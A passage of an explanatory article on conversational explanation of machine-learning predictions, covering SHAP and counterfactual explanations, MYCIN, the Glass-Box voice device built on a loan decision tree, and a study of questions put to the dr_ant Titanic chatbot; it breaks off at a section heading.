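# Answering questions about a model's decisions by voice and chat, from Glass-Box to language-model narratives

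## What it takes for a model to answer questions about its decisions

Conversational explanation lets a person ask about a machine-learning model's output in ordinary language, by voice or typing, and get a reply in sentences. A machine-learning model is a program trained on past cases rather than written rule by rule, so even its builders often cannot say why it treated one case as it did. Conversational explanation is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field of methods for making such outputs understandable. Its systems range from Glass-Box, a voice device that researchers showed in 2018, through chatbots, to the large language models that since 2023 have written up the reasons for a prediction as a short story. Each system needs to be checked for whether its sentences match what the software computed and whether they help the person make better decisions.

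### A loan model

A bank might score loan applications with a model that receives a few facts about each applicant, called features, such as monthly income, savings, age, type of job and size of the loan. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, the predicted risk that the applicant will not repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. One applicant with a low income and little savings gets a 0.70 and wants to know why. Researchers call this applicant the explainee, the person who asks for and receives an explanation.

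How hard the question is to answer depends a good deal on the bank's model. A small decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. It might refuse an applicant whose income is under 2,000 a month and whose savings are under 1,000, and anyone can follow the tests that led to that decision. A model like this, whose own structure a person can read as its explanation, is a glass-box model. A neural network with a million learned weights contains nothing that an applicant or a loan officer could usefully read. Software has to work from outside the network, typically by feeding it altered applications and recording how the output changes. The result is a post-hoc explanation, and the procedure that computes it is an explanation method.

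Each arrangement has drawbacks. Sokol and Flach (2020), two computer scientists at the University of Bristol, point out in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that post-hoc methods leave the bank free to choose whatever model predicts best. For their own interactive system, they nevertheless picked a decision tree, because they could inspect its structure and so guarantee that the explanations were correct.

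A correct explanation can still be hard to follow. Sokol and Flach, in *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*, dispute the common belief that decision trees are self-explanatory. A large tree can apply twenty tests to an applicant before it reaches a leaf. Reading out all twenty would explain a refusal accurately but wouldn't tell the applicant which ones mattered. So even a system with a glass-box model needs a way to select what to include in an explanation.

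### Two kinds of answer

The bank could tell the applicant what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In Sokol and Flach's example, from a model trained on a public set of German credit records, the applicant did not get the loan but would have got it as a skilled employee instead of an unskilled resident. For the applicant with a predicted risk of 0.70, the explanation might be that with 6,000 in savings instead of 400, the risk would have been 0.48 and the bank would have approved the loan. An explanation method finds such statements by searching for changes to the inputs that flip the outcome, usually favoring few and small changes.

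A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. A higher income, a smaller loan or ten more years of age might each have changed the decision on a loan application, but the applicant can't change their age. Sokol and Flach therefore let the person receiving the explanation limit which features, and how many, may appear in the "had this been different" part.

The other common answer is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP, the most widely used method for producing one, is based on Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout.

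Suppose the loan model uses only income and savings. The predicted risk is 0.30 when neither is known, 0.50 when only income is known, 0.40 when only savings are known, and 0.70 when both are known. Together, the two features raise the risk by 0.40, which must be split between them. Income raises the risk by 0.20 if it is added first (from 0.30 to 0.50), but by 0.30 if it is added after savings (from 0.40 to 0.70). Shapley's solution is to average each feature's contribution over the possible orders.

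| Order | Income adds | Savings adds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Savings first | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Income therefore contributes 0.25 and savings 0.15. Added to the starting value of 0.30, they give back the prediction of 0.70 exactly.

For any number of features, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula:

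$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\left[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\right]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and $f(x_S)$ is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in brackets is how much the prediction changes when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half, so a plain average was enough above.

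The number of groups in the formula doubles with every added feature, from 512 with nine features to about a million with twenty. For most models, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups, although an algorithm called TreeSHAP can compute them exactly in reasonable time for models made of decision trees. A trained model also normally needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what "savings unknown" means. A common choice is to average the predictions over the savings of other applicants. A different choice can give different contributions, which will still add up to the prediction.

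An applicant who hears "income 0.25, savings 0.15" learns that income counted for more, but not what income would have been enough. A pay rise would not necessarily lower the risk by 0.25. A counterfactual explanation gives the income that would have been enough but does not show how the 0.40 divides between income and savings. Neither kind of explanation answers every question, so a system that takes questions has to work out which question each person is asking.

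### Three steps, and how each can fail

Every system from Glass-Box onward goes through the same three steps. It interprets the question, computes an answer, and puts the answer into words.

Interpreting a user's question is harder than it looks to the people building the system. "Why did you refuse me?" could be a request for an attribution, a counterfactual explanation, or the bank's lending policy, which the model does not contain. Software can interpret "And if I saved more?" only if it has kept track of the previous exchange. When interpretation fails, the user may get a correct answer to a different question and be unable to tell from the reply.

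The second step can fail because the explanation method misdescribes the model. It may have sampled too few groups of features, or probed the model with applicants who could not exist, such as a retired nineteen-year-old. Explainer fidelity is the agreement between what the explanation method computed and how the model behaves. The fact that SHAP contributions add up does not prove fidelity. In the example above, contributions of 0.20 and 0.20 would also sum to 0.40, but they would be wrong. Offering several methods side by side does not prove it either. Sokol and Flach warn that different methods can give contradictory evidence for the same outcome.

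The system must then put the explanation into words. Older systems filled in sentence templates, which left little room for invention. A language model writes a narrative, which is connected prose that explains the prediction, but this prose may not match the numbers behind it. Narrative faithfulness is the agreement between a narrative and the explanation method's output. "Your low savings were the main reason" is unfaithful if the SHAP values are 0.15 for savings and 0.25 for income. A sentence about a recent job change is also unfaithful if no such feature exists.

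Narrative faithfulness and explainer fidelity can each fail without the other. A narrative may accurately repeat numbers that misdescribe the model, or it may misreport numbers that were right. The applicant sees only the finished paragraph and cannot detect either error. Testing narrative faithfulness requires only comparing the text with the saved numbers, while testing explainer fidelity requires running tests on the model itself.

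### The case for a conversation

None of this shows that a model should converse, since a bank could print a counterfactual explanation and three SHAP values on the refusal letter. The best-known argument for conversation is in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review based on more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller objected that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had spent decades studying how people explain things to one another.

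The main finding is that people explain by contrast. Somebody who asks "Why P?" nearly always means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

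The refused applicant might be asking why the model refused them rather than approving them, why it refused them when it approved a colleague on the same salary, or why it refused them now when it approved them last year. Each question has a different foil and a different answer. If the foil is the colleague, income cannot be the reason, however large its SHAP value, but savings might be. SHAP always measures from the prediction with no features known, which amounts to a comparison with something like the average applicant, and this may not be the comparison the applicant asked for.

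Contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to mention the eight legs and leave out the wings, eyes and stingers. But people tend to leave the foil, here the beetle, unspoken. Listeners infer it from wording and tone, and typed questions don't carry tone. Software can guess the foil, assume whatever is normal for such cases, or ask. Asking takes a second turn, and that seems to be the main argument for dialogue. However, Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions, typically those people ask from curiosity, have no foil and call for the whole causal story.

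People also fit an explanation to the listener. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to somebody else. Some believed that their listener already knew about George's character, and others that the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. They chose the cause they thought the listener didn't know. Including irrelevant details can make the relevant ones less influential. In another set of experiments, participants predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the experimenters added irrelevant details, the predictions moved toward the middle. The effect went away when participants learned that the details had been picked at random, so it apparently came from assuming that people mention things for a reason. A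 paragraph that works through all twenty features of a loan application may likewise lead readers to give too little weight to the features that mattered.

Miller's review supports voice devices and chatbots in particular less than enthusiasts tend to suggest. Miller notes that the models of explanatory dialogue do not depend on language, and that a person could ask by clicking on a picture and get the answer as another picture. The experiments also concern people explaining to people. Some of the review is hard to reconcile with narrative faithfulness, because Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes serve better where the aim is trust or getting somebody to act well. A bank that wants fewer complaints might prefer such an explanation, even though the applicant wants the real reason for the decision.

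The philosopher Douglas Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines an explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. An argument gives somebody reasons to accept a claim they doubt, whereas an explanation helps them understand something they already accept. The applicant, for example, does not doubt that they were refused. In Walton's example, Arlene explains the office photocopier to Bob. Bob has used photocopiers before, so Arlene skips the general principles. When he asks how to get one-sided originals onto both sides of the page, his question shows her what he doesn't understand, and she tells him the steps for that.

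On this view, what matters is whether the other party now understands, so nobody can judge an explanation by its text alone. Asking them whether they understand is not a reliable test, because, as Walton cautions, confidence in having understood can be badly misleading. A recent experiment by Lukassen and colleagues fits this warning. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers and found that narratives raised the models' stated confidence without raising their accuracy on any of five tasks. Because the readers were language models, this is weak evidence about loan applicants.

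According to Miller, Walton's later work adds a second exchange, the examination dialogue, in which the explainer tests the explainee's understanding. The explainee has to answer a new question, not just repeat the explanation. A loan applicant, for example, might be asked whether the model would approve them if their savings doubled and their income stayed the same. An applicant who has only memorised "income and savings" will have to guess. Walton also provided a rule for stopping on practical grounds, because otherwise a person who keeps failing to understand could ask for explanations forever. Sokol and Flach surveyed this literature in 2020 and found most of it purely theoretical, with little uptake in working tools.

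### MYCIN, and why its method did not carry over

Computers had answered typed questions about their own reasoning long before that. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, was the best-known of the 1970s expert systems, programs that applied rules written down from human specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is working on in English: the organism is already known to be gram-negative and rod-shaped, among other things, so if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, and MYCIN explains that it is trying to find the family in order to identify the organism. HOW moves back down, to show how MYCIN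 established a fact. Asked about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN could answer these questions because it kept a record of every goal and rule it had tried, and had a phrase template for each of the 60 or so building blocks of its rules. The feature began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project. One of them, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command to display the current rule in program code, and the group realised that doctors could use it too if the rule was displayed in English.

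MYCIN also took free-form questions, and handled them in the same three steps as its successors. It matched the typed words against a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and some 50 patterns, looked up the relevant rules or records, and filled in an answer template. Explainer fidelity was hardly an issue, since MYCIN displayed the same rules it used. But it did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to restate the subject in every question. *The retrospective* reports that simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN also had no justification for its rules, such as the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained none of this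 information. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that explanations of this kind, which were edited printouts of a program's proof, helped people debug a system but were of limited value to most users.

MYCIN could print its rules because people had written them, in terms that doctors use. A neural network that learned from data to score loans has no rule about savings to print, and a full record of its reasoning would be a very long list of multiplications. Miller suggests that the newer wave of XAI neglected interaction largely because researchers first had to find ways to simplify models that nobody could read, whereas the earlier programs needed much less simplifying and pursued explicit goals that a dialogue could follow. A learned decision tree falls in between. Software can still print its branches, but no specialist chose the cut-off at 2,000 a month, and the only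 reason for it is that it fitted the past cases.

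## Glass-Box, the voice device of 2018

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box on a model of this in-between kind, a decision tree trained on past loans. They showed it in July 2018 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, where visitors could play a loan applicant and ask aloud why the application had failed. Their three-page demonstration paper, *Glass-Box* (2018), describes it as the first prototype, to their knowledge, to explain a machine-learning model's predictions through spoken dialogue. Other interactive tools relied on charts. Sokol and Flach objected that charts assume some experience with such tools and can show only a few features at once.

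### The device and its ten applicants

The first version ran on Amazon's Alexa. At the time, outside developers had to process their data on a web server that Alexa called, and Sokol and Flach found that this held the project back. They switched to Google's AIY Voice Kit, a set of hardware and software for building voice-controlled devices. They still relied on cloud services for speech recognition and speech synthesis, which they say they could not have built themselves. They also added a web page that displayed a transcript of the conversation and let people type instead of talking.

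Once a question was in text form, it went to a language module that Sokol and Flach had built with Rasa, an open-source chatbot toolkit. Such software sorts a sentence into one of a fixed list of question types, called intents, and picks out details such as the name of a feature. Simple logic then turned the question into a rule about which features the answer had to include or leave out. Another component searched the decision tree for an answer that obeyed the rule, and the interface put the result into a sentence and read it aloud. If the software had no answer, the reply was "I cannot help you with this query." Sokol and Flach give no figure for how often that happened or how often the module mistook one question for another.

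The device needed an applicant's details before anyone could ask about a decision. At first it asked visitors for their details one at a time, which became tedious with 13 features. Sokol and Flach then invented ten applicants and printed each one on a card with a QR code that visitors could scan to load the details. Visitors could still change a detail by talking, for example by saying "I am 27 years old, not 45." In hindsight, Sokol and Flach thought a web form would have been better than voice for entering details.

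Sokol and Flach trained the tree on a standard public dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). It holds 1,000 loans with 20 facts about each, such as the borrower's age, the length of the loan in months and a savings band (for example, 100 to 500 Deutschmarks). A label marks each borrower as a good or bad credit risk. Sokol and Flach used only some of the features, and had to annotate them by hand. The software needed these annotations to translate the code A172 into "unskilled resident", to account for the fact that people can cancel a credit card but can't become younger, and to identify gender as a feature on which a lender should not discriminate.

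### Turning a question into a constraint

Glass-Box's decision tree had only two possible outcomes, so users did not have to name the foil, the alternative outcome they had in mind. Anyone who asked why the tree predicted "bad" was asking why it did not predict "good". For models with more outcomes, Sokol and Flach suggest asking the user to name the alternative, assuming the second most likely outcome, or giving one answer for each alternative. In Glass-Box, the wording of a visitor's question determined which facts about the applicant the answer could change.

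A plain "Why?" returned the shortest of all the counterfactual explanations, the one that changed the fewest things. "Why despite my savings?" ruled out any explanation that changed savings, while "Why given my savings?" required one that did. Visitors could combine the two forms. By repeating a question, they could go through all the remaining explanations from shortest to longest, until the device announced that there were no more.

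For a "What if?" question, the visitor rather than the device describes an altered applicant, and the tree classifies that applicant without any search. The visitor can start from the applicant on the card or from one that the device has just offered as an explanation, and so test how far an answer extends.

When a person asks "Is the decision fair?", the device searches for a counterfactual explanation that changes a protected feature. Sokol and Flach had marked which features were protected against discrimination, and could also mark combinations of features. If the search finds such an explanation, the device reports unfair treatment, and the person can ask further questions about it. This can detect a tree that uses gender directly, but it would miss one that used a stand-in for gender, such as a job that few women hold, because changing the gender alone would not alter the decision.

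The *Glass-Box* paper lists only three requests: a plain explanation, one that avoids a given feature, and a list of all the explanations. "Why given?", "What if?" and the fairness question appear in the later accounts. In a sample dialogue in the 2020 article, the device declines a loan and explains that it would have approved it if the applicant had earned more than £1,000 instead of £750. The applicant asks what else would have changed the decision, disregarding income and type of employment, and the device answers that paying back two existing loans would have. The dialogue is probably an illustration and not a recording, since the German credit data has no column for income.

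Unlike MYCIN, Glass-Box kept track of the conversation. It stored a person's earlier questions and the features they had mentioned, so it could avoid repeating an answer and bring up features they had not considered. It assumed that a follow-up question was about the current subject, and it announced any change of subject. Sokol and Flach point out that an unfamiliar explanation may also conflict with what the person believes about lending and make them trust the device less. They did not test how to balance this risk against the benefit of bringing up new features.

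### How the search works

Every path through a decision tree ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. The software lists all the tests in the tree as conditions and describes each leaf by them. A condition is true or false at a leaf, or it does not apply because the path to that leaf never reaches the test, as Sokol and Flach explained in *Desiderata for Interpretability* (2019). The distance between two leaves is the number of conditions that are true at one and false at the other. A condition missing from either path counts as zero. For two leaves *p* and *q*, this can be written as

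$$d(p,q)=\sum_{k \in P \cap Q} |p_k-q_k|$$

where *P* and *Q* are the sets of conditions on the two paths, and $p_k$ is 1 if condition *k* is true at leaf *p* and 0 if it is false. The software computes these distances for every pair of leaves. When somebody asks "Why?", it finds the applicant's leaf, looks up the nearest leaf with the other decision, and turns the conditions that differ into a sentence.

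In a small invented example, a five-leaf tree tests savings first. With savings of 500 or more, it gives "good" if the loan runs for 24 months or less, and "bad" if it runs longer. With lower savings, it gives "bad" to anyone aged 25 or under and applies the same 24-month test to everyone older.

| Leaf | Savings of 500 or more | Older than 25 | Loan of 24 months or less | Decision | Distance from C |
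|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | does not apply | true | good | 1 |
| B | true | does not apply | false | bad | 1 |
| C | false | false | does not apply | bad | 0 |
| D | false | true | true | good | 1 |
| E | false | true | false | bad | 1 |

An applicant aged 23 with savings of 200 wants an 18-month loan. The tree sends this applicant to leaf C, where the decision is to refuse the loan. Leaves A and D have the decision "good". The paths to C and A share only the savings condition, which differs, so the distance between them is 1. The paths to C and D share the savings and age conditions, and only age differs, so that distance is also 1. The device can answer "had your savings been 500 or more" or "had you been older than 25". Both answers are correct, because an 18-month loan passes the duration test on the path to either leaf.

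Two leaves can differ in only one condition even when they are far apart in the tree. Leaves A and C, for example, are on opposite sides of the tree's first test. This is why Sokol and Flach did not simply look for a neighbouring leaf.

The questions then work out as follows.

| Question | Effect on the search | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | No restriction | Savings of 500 or more, or age over 25 |
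| Why despite savings? | Savings must not change | Age over 25 |
| Why given savings? | Savings must change | Savings of 500 or more |
| Why despite savings and age? | Neither may change | No explanation left |
| What if the loan ran for 12 months? | No search, only a new classification | Still refused |
| Is the decision fair? | A protected feature must change | Unfair, if age carries the protected mark |

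A plain "Why?" produces a tie between savings and age. The distances give no reason to prefer savings, even though the applicant can save money but can't choose to get older. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, call the choice between equally short explanations an open question. A year later they suggested ways to choose, such as giving each feature a cost, preferring the leaf that holds more past cases, or letting the applicant decide.

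### A longer loan

If the same applicant wants a loan for 36 months instead of 18, the application still ends at leaf C, because the path to it never tests the length of the loan. The distances stay the same, so A and D are still the nearest leaves with the decision "good". But raising savings to 500 would now lead to leaf B, where the tree refuses the loan because it is too long. Being older than 25 would lead to leaf E, where the tree also refuses it. The applicant needs two changes, a shorter loan and either higher savings or greater age, but the distance counts only one.

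This failure is inferred from the published description. Sokol and Flach do not report it, and their code may contain a check that the papers leave out. They do write that their method is guaranteed to produce every possible counterfactual explanation for an applicant, which the leaf distance alone would not ensure. The software could easily check an explanation by setting savings to 500, running the altered applicant through the tree, and discarding the explanation if the decision was still "bad". It could also measure distance from the applicant instead of the leaf, by counting how many conditions on the path to each "good" leaf the applicant fails. For the 36-month loan, that gives the correct count of two for both A and D.

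Without a check, the device could contradict itself. It could answer "Why?" by saying that savings of 500 would have been enough, then answer "What if I had savings of 500?" with a refusal, because it answers "What if?" by running the tree. The fairness question could cause more trouble by flagging age discrimination against an applicant whom the tree would refuse at any age.

Sokol and Flach chose a decision tree to guarantee correct explanations. But a search that omits one of the tree's conditions can still misdescribe the tree, so even with a glass-box model, someone needs to check whether the explanations match the model.

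### Strange answers and faulty labels

Some explanations were odd because they reflected oddities in the model. Sokol and Flach give several examples that their system produced from the German data. One refused applicant would have got the loan with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account or with an account whose status was unknown. Another, who had asked for £836, would have been approved for £663 or less, or for anything between £883 and £1,285. Decision trees often have gaps like this, which the person who trained the tree may not have noticed, so Sokol and Flach recommend counterfactual explanations as a debugging tool.

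Sokol and Flach also trained a decision tree on credit records from a contest for explainable models run by the credit-scoring company FICO. According to one explanation, an applicant rated "bad" would have been rated "good" with 10 or fewer satisfactory credit accounts instead of 20. They present this as an ordinary example, but it seems at least as strange as the ones from the German data.

Glass-Box's fairness example relies on a column that doesn't reliably record sex. The system reported that one applicant's outcome would have changed had the applicant been male instead of a married, separated or divorced female. In November 2019, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* corrected the dataset, warning of "severe errors" in the descriptions of its codes. Sex and marital status share one column, in which single men have the same code as women who are not single, so the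 "female" applicant could have been a single man.

The tree may have treated that code differently, in which case the explanation described the model correctly but was wrong about the person. Comparing the sentence with the search result would not have revealed the error, because both relied on the same wrong labels. The strange result about savings accounts could have a similar cause. The pound signs are also misleading, because the loans were in Deutschmarks and date from 1973 to 1975, and someone had transformed the amounts using a formula that is now unknown.

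### How answers give the model away

Each answer from Glass-Box reveals at least one exact threshold in its decision tree, such as the age in "Had you been older than 25". Sokol and Flach warn that a person who asks enough questions could reconstruct the whole model. A competitor might do this to copy the model, and an applicant might do it to learn what to write on the form.

Someone could work out the whole example tree by asking Glass-Box questions. The 23-year-old's two explanations reveal the thresholds for savings and age, and a refused applicant with savings of 600 and a 36-month loan would learn the 24-month limit. Three yes-or-no conditions divide all applicants into eight groups, so eight "What if?" questions would then show how the tree treats everybody. An outsider would not know that there were only three conditions and would have to keep asking to be sure. A real tree also has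 many more conditions, although some explanations reveal several at once. One explanation from the FICO tree listed four, each with its number.

Other kinds of model can leak people's data. A nearest-neighbour model classifies an applicant by comparing them with stored past cases, and Sokol and Flach point out that its counterfactual explanations can expose those cases.

The researchers suggest limiting the number of questions from users whom the operator does not trust, adding random noise to the thresholds, or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older". They concede that noise may reduce users' trust in the system. Vague phrases are less informative, though an earlier study they cite found that people liked them. An applicant with savings of 200 who hears that "somewhat higher savings" would have helped does not learn that the target is 500.

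In 2019, Sokol and Flach left open how many explanations an attacker would need. Researchers have since answered this for particular kinds of model by developing attacks on them. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs a decision tree, or a model made of many trees, as a copy that gives the same output for every possible input. The attack also needs fewer queries than earlier ones. The guarantee depends on optimal counterfactual explanations, which make the smallest possible change. Glass-Box minimises the number of changed conditions rather than the size of the change, so the attack might need adapting.

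An approximate copy is easier to make. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues on a model trained on Adult, a dataset of census records. Knowing only the distribution of each feature separately, they used 1,000 queries to obtain a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Another attack, DualCF, requests a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that counterfactual, giving the attacker a point on each side of the boundary between the two decisions. A bank that put something like Glass-Box online today would have to assume that a determined user could copy the model.

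### What visitors thought of it

Sokol and Flach collected comments from 6 experts at IJCAI and 11 visitors to a local research festival open to the public. They approached only people who had shown an interest in the device, and let them talk freely, with a few guiding questions when needed. Most enjoyed asking questions aloud, but some found the device's voice "slow", "unnatural" and "clunky". Some turned it off and read the answers on the web page instead. The spoken answers also tended to be too long, usually because the device repeated the restrictions the visitor had just set, to confirm them.

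Many visitors were satisfied with the answers and said that the tailored explanations gave them the information they wanted, which the default explanation had not. This is weak support for letting people steer an explanation. The seventeen visitors already liked the look of the device, so they are not a fair sample, and Sokol and Flach write "many" and "some" without giving numbers. The study also did not test whether the visitors could predict the tree's decisions afterwards, or make better decisions of their own.

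The most common worry was that visitors could not argue with the device to convince it that a decision was wrong or that the explanation missed something about their case. In Walton's terms, they wanted an argument because they did not accept the decision, but Glass-Box could only give explanations. A visitor could correct an applicant's age but could not object to the use of age. Sokol and Flach planned to add a formal type of dialogue for challenging explanations. If these challenges were also to change the model, it would have to be a model that can be revised after training, which limits the options.

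The researchers also noticed that people applied an explanation of one case to similar-looking cases. In the example, the 23-year-old with the 18-month loan might tell a friend that savings of 500 are enough, and the friend might then apply for a 36-month loan. Sokol and Flach had proposed stating the conditions under which an explanation holds, such as "provided you do not change your mortgage and keep the same job." Glass-Box did not state such conditions, but visitors got a warning before they started and could use "What if?" to check a similar case.

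A later user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), found a related problem. Participants understood what an explanation stated well but struggled to recognise what it left out. They tended to assume that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones, although such an explanation doesn't rank features. They were also worse at spotting the missing information when the model was a decision tree than when it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Glass-Box explained a decision tree in easily understood sentences, which seem especially open to this kind of mistake.

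### The study that did not appear

Sokol and Flach had announced a more formal user study for IJCAI to compare their counterfactual explanations with explanations taken directly from the structure of the tree. Attendees would fill in a questionnaire about the reasons and important factors they had identified with each type of explanation. The study would have tested the claim that a large tree does not explain itself.

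The study was apparently never published. The 2019 abstract lists a very similar comparison as future work, and the 2020 article contains only the informal comments. *Kacper Sokol*, an online bibliography that runs to 2024, lists no matching title. In place of evidence from users, Sokol and Flach compared their method with a checklist of desirable properties, including truthfulness, brevity and interactivity, and concluded that it had them all. They had compiled the checklist themselves, and they describe such comparisons as a step to take before user studies.

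The two researchers eventually published a small experiment, but on a tool without conversation. Sokol and Flach's *LIMETREE* (2025) explains a model's prediction by fitting a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around that case. Eight people used it and LIME, an established method that fits a linear formula, to answer questions about how an image classifier would behave. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet all eight rated LIME as easy or very easy to use and the tree as difficult or very difficult. An experiment with eight people proves little, but it is a reason for caution about the satisfied visitors at the festival, since people may do worse with explanations they find easier. Sokol and Flach left large user studies to future work.

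### Hidden operators and planned stories

Building Glass-Box took a lot of work, even with ready-made parts for speech and language. A new dataset would require new annotations and possibly a newly trained language module. Sokol and Flach concluded that the effort is worthwhile mostly for people who intend to deploy such a system. For research on explanations, they recommend a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person does the work of the interface. The operator reads the participant's question, runs the explanation software and passes on the answer, but may choose only from a fixed set of actions. This keeps a clumsy voice or a misunderstood question from spoiling a test of the explanations. It also takes much less work, although it can't show whether software would have understood the same questions.

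The *Glass-Box* paper also announces plans for written summaries of the dialogue, which would give the reasons for a decision, and a screen for charts. In their research summary of the same year, Sokol and Flach planned to combine an applicant's details with the counterfactual explanations from the conversation into a coherent story. They pointed to British government guidance for the self-employed, which explains rules with examples. By 2020 they had in mind a short record for the applicant to keep, more like a court transcript. It would include only the explanations that the applicant had challenged or examined in detail, and leave out those that matched what the applicant already believed.

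## What people asked when given a chatbot, 2020 to 2022

Glass-Box could answer only the kinds of question that Sokol and Flach had planned for. In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) set out to learn what people would ask if they could say anything. They objected that developers kept inventing explanation methods without studying what the people receiving the explanations needed. They built a chatbot named dr_ant, shared it online and sorted the questions that came in. To their knowledge, nobody had studied people's needs through conversations with a machine-learning model before.

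### Dr_ant and its 40 intents

The chatbot Dr_ant answered questions about a model that predicts a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic from details such as age, gender, ticket class and fare. Kuźba and Biecek chose this problem because a wide audience could easily picture it. They wanted a model that nobody could read directly, so they used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Dr_ant therefore needed post-hoc explanations, unlike Glass-Box. Users could describe a passenger in their own words or play one of two ready-made passengers. They typed their questions or spoke them, using the browser's speech recognition.

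Kuźba and Biecek built the chatbot, dr_ant, with Dialogflow, a Google toolkit that works much like the one behind Glass-Box. It sorted each message into one of 40 intents and picked out any details the software needed. "What if I had been older?" became a what-if intent with the variable "age". The software then varied that feature, held the others fixed and plotted the predicted chance of survival. Because the plot covered a range of ages, the software did not have to ask how much older the user meant. "I'm 20 year old woman" became an intent for entering several details at once, with the age 20 and the gender female. A number on its own could be an age or a fare, and dr_ant used the previous exchange to decide which.

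The classifier learned from 874 example sentences, about 22 per intent. Some came from early conversations with the chatbot. A developer looked for messages it had misclassified, corrected them by hand and retrained it. Kuźba and Biecek do not report how often it still made mistakes.

The chatbot could give the wrong kind of answer even when it classified a message as intended. It answered "Which feature is the most important?" with a feature attribution for the current passenger, but the user may well have meant the most important feature across all passengers, which can be a different one. Kuźba and Biecek distinguished these two meanings when they analysed the conversations, but the chatbot matched the ambiguous question to a single intent.

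### What 621 conversations contained

The study used two weeks of conversations, separate from those that supplied training sentences. Kuźba and Biecek discarded conversations that were completely off topic or had fewer than three user messages. That left 621 dialogues with 5,675 queries, with a median of 7 queries per dialogue and a maximum of 83. The researchers grouped similar questions without regard to the chatbot's own intents, and counted how many dialogues contained each type at least once.

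| Type of question | Example or description | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Why | "explain it to me" | 73 |
| What if | "what if I'm older" | 72 |
| What do you know about me | Suggested by a button in the chatbot | 57 |
| Data | "how many women survived" | 54 |
| Feature importance | "Does gender influence the survival chance" | 31 |
| How to improve | "what should I do to survive" | 24 |
| Comparing categories | "which class has the highest survival chance" | 22 |
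| Best or worst cases | "who is most likely to survive" | 20 |
| The model itself | Its algorithm, code or accuracy | 14 |
| Contrastive | Why two passengers got different predictions | 1 |

Nobody asked about passengers similar to themselves or asked a follow-up question about a plot.

The counts add up to 368. Since one dialogue could contain several types, at least 253 of the 621 dialogues, or 41%, contained none of them. The table has no row for describing a passenger or asking for the prediction, so many of these people probably did only that. "Why", the most common question, came up in 12% of dialogues. The counts support Kuźba and Biecek's conclusion that users talked about the model's decisions more than its performance metrics, but they do not support the claim that most people who get a prediction go on to ask for an explanation. The share who asked for one might have been different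 with the shortest conversations included, since somebody could have asked for a prediction, asked why and left.

The users were also an unusual group. Kuźba and Biecek shared dr_ant in the data science community, and some of the questions reflect that background. Few people refused a loan would ask whether a dataset is imbalanced, for example. In an earlier announcement, *xaibot* (2019), SmarterPoland.pl had told users of R, a programming language for statistics, that they could chat about their chances of survival, the variables that influenced survival and ways to increase their odds. The chatbot itself hinted at only one question, "what do you know about me", as Kuźba and Biecek write, but anyone who had read the announcement would have arrived with other suggestions in mind.

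Suggested questions can account for a large share of what people ask. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people sent 1,946 queries about loan applications to an assistant that ran on a large language model. About 40% were based on five questions that the researchers displayed as hints. Others were greetings or requests for the assistant's opinion of an applicant.

Some of dr_ant's users asked about race, nationality or income, none of which the model used. Kuźba and Biecek point out that ticket class and fare, which the model did use, are strongly correlated with income and could stand in for it.

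### The missing contrastive questions

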